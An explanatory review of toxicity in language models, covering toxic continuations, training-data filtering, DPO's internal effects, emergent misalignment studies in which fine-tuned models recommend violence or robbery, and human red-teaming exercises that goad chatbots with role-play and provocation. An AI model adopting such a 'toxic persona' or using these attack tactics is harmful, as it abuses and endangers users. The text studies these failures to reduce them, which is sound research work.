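More than a third of the non-toxic openings, at least 27,000 of 77,000, are the first halves of sentences that became toxic later. Because of how the researchers sampled, half of the original sentences, about 50,000, were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 openings were toxic. Half-sentences from a random web page would probably have produced fewer toxic continuations.

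The models also produced toxic text without an opening. Given only the marker that starts a new text, all five reached an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 tries, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 unprompted tries. These tries all start from the same marker, so differences between openings don't complicate the formula, which gives a rate of about 1.6% per try.

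CTRL's Wikipedia label made its unprompted text much less toxic. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the model an opening from the web, as the small gap between CTRL's two rows in the table shows. A dozen words of text apparently influence what the model writes next more than a label does.

For 1,225 of the openings, all five models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but others were harmless fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of". A quotation mark usually introduces speech, and people quoted on web pages are often angry. At least a tenth of the 1,225 openings came from unreliable news sites or from pages shared in Reddit communities that the site has since banned or restricted.

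These are historical results. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a similar 20-token test on newer base models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The paper rescores every method it compares because Perspective API changes over time, so a score from 2020 can't be compared with one from 2026.

### Toxic text in the training collections

Gehman and colleagues also scored the training text with Perspective API, which rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic and 4.3% of those in WebText, the collection that OpenAI built for GPT-2. Each collection holds about eight million documents, so roughly 170,000 and 340,000 documents were rated toxic. A separate Perspective API score for sexual content flagged 3.1% of OpenWebText and 4.4% of WebText.

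When OpenAI built WebText, it left out pages from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities, yet the toxic share of WebText was twice that of OpenWebText. A great deal of toxic text remained despite the list, but the two collections cover different periods, so the comparison doesn't show that the list made things worse. The researchers compare both shares with an earlier estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive, and suggest that the collections reflect how much toxic content is on the web.

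At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents had been shared in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's own training text included at least 40,000 documents shared in a quarantined community for supporters of Donald Trump and 4,000 shared in a banned white-nationalist one. News sites with a poor record for accuracy also tended to have a larger share of toxic articles.

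None of this proves that the toxic documents cause the toxic output. Researchers got better evidence by training GPT-2 further on documents picked for their toxicity scores.

### Attempts to clean up GPT-2

They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and another copy on a similar number of the most toxic. They also tried several remedies that required less computation. The table gives the toxicity probability for each.

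| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Further training with toxicity labels | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Boosting non-toxic words | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Guided decoding (10 tries, not 25) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

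Further training greatly increased or decreased toxicity, which is strong evidence that the content of the training text matters. The training hardly affected how well GPT-2 predicted ordinary web text. The opening also affects the output, as the row for toxic text shows. The copy trained on toxic text had a 93% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 tries with no prompt, but a 77% chance with harmless openings.

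The copy trained on the cleanest documents still had a 59% chance of failing on toxic openings. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have memorized some toxic text from its original training, or that such text is harder to unlearn because it stands out.

The word filter gave any word on a public list of profanity and slurs a probability of zero. This only cut the figure for non-toxic openings from 0.48 to 0.43. A model can still call a whole nation stupid without using any word on the list.

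Guided decoding uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal state away from toxicity before each token. Its 0.17 is the lowest probability in the table, but it can't be fairly compared with the other results. The method took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only ten continuations per opening and used a tenth of the openings. They also ran it on a larger version of GPT-2. With 25 continuations per opening, the probability could have been as high as 0.37 (1 − 0.83^2.5) if all the openings were equally risky, and lower if the failures clustered in certain openings. Guided decoding may therefore have been better or worse than further training, which scored 0.23.

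### Filtering before training

To reduce toxic output, many developers have removed toxic text from the training data before training, using lists of forbidden words or classifiers that score each document.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested the effect of filtering a small research corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the trained model's measured bias and slightly hurt its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences from the original corpus instead hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the improvement came from removing toxic sentences in particular. The researchers measured bias, not toxic output, and used tiny models, but few studies of filtering include this kind of control.

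Filtering training text can do harm when harmless text is misclassified as abuse. In the RealToxicityPrompts data, texts that were more likely to be in African American English tended to have higher toxicity scores (the correlation was 0.16 for openings and 0.21 for the human-written second halves). Gehman and colleagues predicted that filtering by Perspective API would remove text by African American authors and leave models worse at handling the way those authors write.

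In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues measured this kind of loss in C4, a widely used web collection whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled as African American English, against about 6% of those it labeled as white American English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned being gay or lesbian, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual. A model trained on few such pages has less chance to learn what ordinary life is like for the people in them.

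Rewriting toxic sentences keeps more of the text than deleting them. In the small-corpus experiment, a language model rewrote nearly all the toxic sentences. The rewriting slightly improved the trained model's performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases and style. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that training on rewritten text substantially reduced toxic output with little effect on other tasks. The paper acknowledges that stronger rewriting can flatten sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric, which a model needs to write a convincing villain.

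Another way to limit the damage is to filter smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents to reduce models' medical ability. This worked as well as document filtering and did less harm to the models' other abilities. Their largest filtered models were only about as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Abuse may be harder to remove than medicine, though, because a user can put a few insults in the prompt for the model to imitate, whereas a model that has never read about a drug can't give the dose.

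A filter also has to find the most harmful tokens, which may not be the rudest. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how much each training token contributes to a model's toxic behavior, then suppressed the influence of the worst ones during training. The standard technique for tracing behavior back to training documents failed to find the harmful ones, so they had to adapt it. They could make the estimates with a smaller model in place of the larger one, which reduces the computation needed.

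### The case for keeping some toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of the training data can also make a model worse at recognizing toxicity, which matters if the model is meant to moderate comments. A 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found this effect, along with weaker performance on most question-answering subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and also argues that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

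Their argument starts from how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of them must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

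Here v_i and v_j are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informality, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes its writing more formal. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. With more examples, its entanglement fell toward the average.

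They then trained small but real language models of one billion parameters, two on each mixture of text. Every mixture contained the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, and simple classifiers could detect it more accurately from the models' internal states.

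To test whether this helped, Li and colleagues applied several corrections to the models and had them continue 3,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings. The table gives Perspective API's toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Trained without 4chan | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering of the internal state | 24.8 | 20.1 |
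| Training on example replies | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before any correction, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the model trained on clean text. After each correction, it was less toxic. The gain was small after training on example replies and large after training on preferences, a method that shows the model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. Toxicity scores were lowest when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the training text, depending on the correction, and rose again above that.

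The result is less clear for stronger steering, which makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. With strong steering, the clean model scored 13.3 for toxicity, and its average prediction penalty on web text rose from 2.60 to 2.88. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and had a similar penalty of 2.85. So when the two models predicted web text about equally well, training on 4chan text gave no advantage on these openings. It did give an advantage on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where the 4chan model scored 8.2 and the clean model scored 19.8.

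Perspective API gives too much weight to swearwords, which is another reason for caution. A model trained on a lot of 4chan text may learn to avoid the forum's vocabulary but keep some of its opinions, and the detector would probably give it a lower toxicity score as a result. Training on toxic text also did not protect the model from attack without steering. Software that searches for prompts that break a model's defenses got harmful output from both the clean model and the 4chan model on about 80% of 200 requests. With strong steering, the rates were 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap of 15 requests that could be partly due to chance.

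Whether to follow this advice depends on who will use the model and in what form. A company that serves only a corrected model might gain from leaving some abuse in the training text, but one that lets anyone download the base model would be distributing the version that scored 46 instead of 31.

Rathi and Radford also offer some evidence that developers may be able to train a model to behave well on a subject even if its training text contained little about it. Their filtered models had lost most of their medical ability, but the researchers could still align them on medical questions. Neither experiment settles the matter for the largest models. The 4chan study used models with a billion parameters, and the filtering study did not test toxicity.

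### What developers filter now

Developers disclose little about how they treat toxic text. The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must include details about the removal of illegal content. The summary form has no equivalent section for lawful but abusive text.

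OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than ten trillion tokens of text, including pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". To remove illegal material, the company may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. In its May 2026 report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it used safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive training content, including sexual content involving minors. The September report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention those classifiers, though OpenAI may still have used them. In that report, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its training text.

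Google names more categories but makes weaker commitments. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 family, says processing "may" include filtering out pornographic or violent content and material that breaks laws against child sexual abuse imagery. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says this filtering happens case by case. Google is firmer about child sexual abuse material, reporting that in 2025 it found and removed a number of instances while preparing training data and passed them to the US clearinghouse for such reports.

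Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as the company's measures against illegal content. It gives no details of how the company treats lawful material such as a racist essay or an explicit novel.

These three companies are not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 such summaries and found vague and incomplete information. None of the three companies publishes what share of its text it removed as toxic, how often its filters caught harmless pages, or which dialects and subjects lost the most text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether today's largest models learned from more or less abuse than GPT-2 did.

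## What safety training changes and what it leaves in place

Even after filtering, a base model has learned from some abusive text, so developers use safety training to make the finished chatbot less likely to produce any. In much of this training, a person or another model reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. If a user complains about a noisy neighbor, one reply might suggest talking to him and the other might call him vermin, and most reviewers would pick the first. The developer collects thousands of these choices and uses them to make the preferred kind of reply more likely and the rejected kind less likely.

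One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by training a second model to predict which replies people prefer. The chatbot then writes new replies, the second model scores them, and the training software raises the probability of replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model and learns from the pairs directly. For each pair, the software calculates a penalty and adjusts the chatbot to reduce it:

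penalty = −ln σ(β ln P − β ln N)

P is the polite reply's current probability divided by its probability before DPO began, and N is the same ratio for the toxic reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, and a higher value keeps the chatbot closer to its original behavior.

At the start of training, P and N are both 1 and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the polite reply and halves that of the toxic one. The expression in brackets is then ln 4, σ is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.22. The size of each adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, so the adjustments shrink as the gap between the replies grows. The toxic reply becomes rarer, but the formula does not set its probability to zero.

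### What changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO to find out whether the training removes the ability to write abuse. The model has 24 layers, each with 4,096 small units. Every unit adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's internal state, multiplied by a strength, m, that depends on the text so far. Together, the units in one layer add:

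m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Some of these lists make particular words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state, then used it to find the 128 units whose lists were closest to the toxic direction. Several of these lists promoted swearwords, while others promoted sexual terms or insults to someone's intelligence. Subtracting one of them from the internal state made the output less toxic.

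The researchers made 24,576 training pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one steered toward toxicity, though about 6,000 pairs were enough. They tested the trained model on 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. Its toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and its average prediction loss on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.08 to 3.15.

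The training had hardly changed the model's parameters, and the toxic lists were still there, but the model used them with less strength, m. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the internal state away from the region that triggers the toxic units. When the researchers made just seven of those units easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write abuse rather than removing it.

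Later work found that quieting the toxic units explains only part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models as they were before DPO, gave the 256 most toxic units in each the strengths those units had after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

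DPO had instead made small changes across all the units. Slightly more than half of the units came to push the output away from toxicity while the rest pushed toward it, and the net effect was to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues also found that the lists had barely changed, so the ability to write abuse probably survives in these models too. But that ability is harder to remove than the first study suggested, because no small group of units accounts for most of the effect. Neither study covered a model with more than eight billion parameters.

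Qi and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This may make a model's good behavior fragile, since the training does less to correct a reply once it has started badly. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed safety training, both with prompts alone and by training a model further.

### Narrow training that brings toxic behavior back

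Further training can also bring back bad behavior even when the new examples contain no abuse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

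A judge model scored each reply for alignment and coherence, and coherent replies that scored very low on alignment were counted as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. These rates don't measure toxic output alone, because misaligned replies include dangerous advice and talk of seizing power as well as threats and bigotry.

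In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers made models slightly more misaligned than absurd ones did. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation.

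The researchers used software to break the model's internal state into 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in that state, and checked which became more active after the training that made it misaligned. They named the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to answer like a comic villain. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior.

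Wang and colleagues suggest that a base model learns to write in many voices because its training text contains many kinds of people. A villain is more likely than a conscientious mechanic to give bad car advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to write in the villain's voice, even when it answers questions about other subjects.

The feature may also work as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared in models trained on mixtures with 25% to 75% bad examples, depending on the subject.

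Wang and colleagues could reverse the damage quickly. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But some kinds of misbehavior did not fully return to their original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because an equally fast recovery in its experiments depended largely on differences in reply length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

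Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then sampled 30 replies to each of eight questions. GPT-4o mini judged between 17% and 35% of the replies to be misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% for copies trained on good advice. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant.

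Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these stories did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. A model may therefore learn to write like a villain from such stories, but more training on them isn't enough to make it write that way by default.

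Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often when they trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only the two largest instruction-following models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one. One test prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had already learned the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

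The different training data probably explains part of the gap between these two studies, since Wang and colleagues found that bad advice did more damage than bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a stricter test, counting a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

That comparison matters because harmless training can also produce some misaligned replies. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% (54 of 918 coherent replies) after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on toilet humor, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious examples caused the misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports more convincing rates of 27% to 35% for three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports, each tested with 1,344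 replies.

These overall rates don't show how much of the bad behavior is abuse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores abusive and toxic content separately from seven other behaviors, including deception and flattery. They applied it to eight open models and 13 sets of training examples, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A company that adapts a chatbot for its own use should therefore check for abuse directly.

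### Role-play, long conversations and offensive text

The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to prompts that ask the model to take on a character, which helps explain why role-play is risky. A chatbot normally writes as a helpful assistant, and helpful assistants rarely insult anyone. If a user asks it to play a pirate captain whose crew has just sunk his ship, abuse becomes a natural continuation. Safety training then has to teach the model to distinguish between a captain cursing his crew and a chatbot cursing the user.

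Offensive text in the prompt also makes offensive output more likely, because abuse often follows abuse in the training text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave 62 models the first halves of web documents and used Perspective API to compare the toxicity of each prompt with that of its continuation. The correlation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.49 for models trained on preferences, so later training weakens the tendency to match the prompt but leaves much of it.

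Perez and colleagues found that in a long conversation, one rude reply makes the next more likely. A conversation of a hundred messages may also look very different from the examples used in safety training. Lee and colleagues' training pairs, for instance, started from single sentences.

Direct evidence on length is more limited. Jain and colleagues used prompts that averaged about 400 tokens, and these led to more toxic output than the shorter prompts in a multilingual version of RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers suspect that length was the reason, but the two sets differed in other ways, and the longer prompts came from web documents, so the result may not apply to conversations.

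### Tuned models on toxicity prompts

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, January 2026) compared base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The researchers used toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, a public test set, and judged the outputs with Perspective API. The table gives what they call toxicity probability.

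| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, but that can't be right, because the base Llama model's average on toxic prompts would then be 0.99, higher than its expected maximum of 0.84. The numbers look more like the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which is how Gehman and colleagues used the term. They are still useful for comparing models within the study. Training reduced toxicity far more on harmless prompts than on toxic ones, where even the better of the two trained models failed most of the time.

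Some of this improvement may come from instruction training, which teaches a model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Jain and colleagues found that base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, while instruction-trained and preference-trained models had lower scores that were almost the same as each other. Different methods of preference training also gave similar results when the models learned from the same data, so the choice of examples may matter more than the choice of method.

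Examples matter especially for implied hate, which demeans a group without using a slur. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested this with DExperts, a method that steers a model while it writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. DExperts uses two extra models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by:

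(expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^α

The researchers set α to 1.5. Suppose the expert gives an insult a 1% chance and the anti-expert gives it 8%. The multiplier is then about 0.044, so the insult becomes much less likely. The software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. But if both models give a politely worded stereotype the same chance, the multiplier is 1 and steering doesn't make it less likely.

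Their results fit this explanation. On web-text openings, 4.2% of continuations by GPT-2 Small scored at least 0.5 on Perspective API, but none did when DExperts steered the model. On prompts from ToxiGen, which lead toward hateful stereotypes while avoiding slurs, 1.5% of the steered continuations still reached that score. Steering also increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

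The 1.5% probably understates the problem, since Perspective API often misses hate that contains no rude words. Surana and colleagues didn't run the unsteered model on ToxiGen, so their results don't show how much DExperts helped there. Preference training could also miss politely worded hate. If the rejected reply in most pairs is crude, a model can reduce its penalty by avoiding crude language, and polite hate may remain about as likely as before.

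### Languages other than English

Much safety training uses English examples, and its effects may not carry over fully to other languages. In 2024, Jain and colleagues tested models in 17 languages, generating ten continuations for each of 5,000 prompts per language. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average toxicity score of 0.197 in the languages with the most text available for training and 0.216 in those with the least. The difference is small, and Perspective API, which produced the scores, may be stricter in some languages than in others. Across the multilingual models they compared, toxicity was high in Hindi and Czech and lowest in Russian and Dutch.

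They also compared two versions of Google's Gemma 7B, both trained on preferences in English. The version trained on choices made by AI was less toxic in English, but the one trained on human choices was less toxic in the other languages. A developer that tested only in English would therefore have picked the version that was more toxic in the others.

Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026), in *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs*, avoided the problem of an uneven detector by having a person label the replies. They sent five models up to 170 harmful requests, each in English and Portuguese. Four of the models belong to TowerLLM, a family that Unbabel built for translation. Two of the three researchers work at Unbabel. The table shows the safe completion rates.

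| Model | English | Portuguese | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 87.7% | 0.8 |
| Vesuvius 3.0 | 77.4% | 75.5% | 1.9 |
| Vesuvius 4.0 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 6.1 |
| Sugarloaf 3.1 | 94.5% | 88.0% | 6.6 |
| Sugarloaf 4.0 | 90.3% | 79.4% | 10.9 |

The gap for GPT-4o is a single extra failure and is not meaningful. The last three models failed about twice as often in Portuguese as in English, and Sugarloaf 4.0 failed 16 times in English and 34 times in Portuguese. The requests covered many kinds of harm, including crime and self-harm, so the gap for toxic and explicit output alone could be larger or smaller.

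Pandeiro and colleagues suggest that the models had less Portuguese training data. They also found that adding a standing instruction to behave safely raised Vesuvius 3.0's rate of safe responses in Portuguese by more than nine points. The model could evidently handle some of these requests safely, but its training hadn't made it likely enough to do so without the instruction.

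## Red-teaming by people

A model can still write abuse after safety training, so developers pay people to try to elicit it before users do. The success rate they report depends heavily on whom they hired, what they told the testers, how long each conversation could run and who judged whether an attack had worked.

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large exercise at Facebook. The researchers hired crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to chat naturally with several bots and goad them into offensive replies. Each conversation had about 14 messages, half of them from the bot. The crowdworkers marked every reply as safe or offensive and guessed what share of the population would object to the offensive ones. Three other people then checked the labels.

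The testers held 5,784 conversations with the bots. About 40% of the messages were offensive, but the testers wrote two-thirds of those, often to provoke the bots. The bots wrote the other third, roughly 10,000 messages, which was about a quarter of all their replies.

Testers can't repeat a live conversation with a second bot, because it would answer the first message differently. Xu and colleagues therefore saved 180 conversations as a fixed test. They had each new model write the next reply and asked people to judge it. The conversations came from many different models so that the test would not target one model's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues also used the transcripts to train a classifier that blocks offensive messages, and Perez and colleagues later trained their own classifier on the same data.

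The length of the conversation limits what testers can find. *LaMDA* (2022) instructed testers of Google's LaMDA chatbot to stop after five exchanges if they had already received an unsafe reply, and after ten if they had not. This meant they could not find attacks that need more than ten exchanges.

### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes a much larger exercise at Anthropic. The models are long obsolete, but the account is unusually complete.

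Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, another freelancing site. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey, 94 were white and one was Hispanic, so the group may have missed insults that other people would have noticed.

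Anthropic told testers to "make the AI behave badly" but did not define harm. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic and write down their plan before they began. It also asked for about four exchanges per conversation, although testers could continue for longer. After each message, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the tester two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic a pair of replies for later training. At the end of the conversation, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

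Testers did not know which of four types of model they were attacking. The plain model was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model generated 16 replies, a second model scored them for harmlessness and the tester saw only the two that scored highest. Anthropic trained the fourth type with human feedback, using the same scoring model. The table gives the number of attacks on each type at each model size.

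| Model type | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Human feedback | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Testers reported success in about 35% of the 38,961 attacks, and their ratings clustered at 0 and 4. The largest prompted model received 46% of the attacks because Anthropic needed those transcripts to train its scoring model. Together, the plain and prompted models received 70% of the attacks, so the overall success rate mostly reflects models with little protection.

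The prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxicity in earlier tests. They suggest that the fixed openings in RealToxicityPrompts are less hostile than the messages of a live tester, who can also change tactics after each reply.

Rejection sampling was the hardest defense to beat, but the researchers thought this was partly because it tended to produce evasive replies. The exercise did not count over-refusals, so it did not penalize these models for evasion.

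Larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack, according to the automated harmlessness scores, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The automated scores also favor these models, because Anthropic had trained them to earn high scores from the same scoring model. Both points weaken the evidence that size made the models safer.

### What the 35% measures

Everyone in the exercise was trying to provoke the model, so 35% is a rate under attack. Getting from there to ordinary use requires three numbers: the share of ordinary conversations that are attacks (a), the share of those attacks that succeed (s) and the share of other conversations that turn toxic anyway (u). Then:

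share of conversations with toxic output = a × s + (1 − a) × u

The exercise estimates only s, the share of attacks that succeed, and only for its own testers and models. If 35% of attacks succeeded, they would produce toxic output in 0.035% of conversations if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, and in 3.5% if one in ten were.

The 35% figure is also not a rate per reply, because four exchanges with two replies each give a tester eight chances to get a harmful reply. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, 34% of such conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

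About 50 of the testers made some 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Testers were paid by the set, and some saved time by asking for an insult about one group after another, changing only a word or two. The main results held up when the researchers adjusted for differences in skill between testers.

However, no adjustment can make up for attacks that nobody tried. Anthropic's staff got offensive text from a model by asking it to play a malevolent character, and they report that the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type.

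Reviewers read 1,000 transcripts to see what the testers had tried, and tagged each with up to two topics. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and nonviolent misconduct such as lying and cheating. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Of the five topics, attacks about nonviolent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Across the whole collection, attempts to get offensive language seemed to work less often than requests for advice on committing violence.

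Anthropic used the transcripts to train its scoring model, then filtered out what looked like personal information and published them. The researchers recognized that someone could use the transcripts to train a deliberately abusive model. They judged that the benefit to other researchers outweighed this risk, partly because few could afford to repeat the work, which had cost at least $60,000 for crowdworkers alone.

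### Experts, volunteers and other languages

Crowdworkers often can't tell whether a technical answer is dangerous, so companies also bring in specialists. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies may offer such experts prestige or free use of the model instead of money.

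By 2026, companies were combining expert testers with automated attackers. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the Technology Coalition, an industry group, explains that people are better at finding new kinds of attack and subtle failures, while automated tests cover more cases. It adds that manual testing generally isn't meant to be statistically representative. Experts focus on areas where they expect the model to fail, so their success rate is an even worse guide than a crowd's to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

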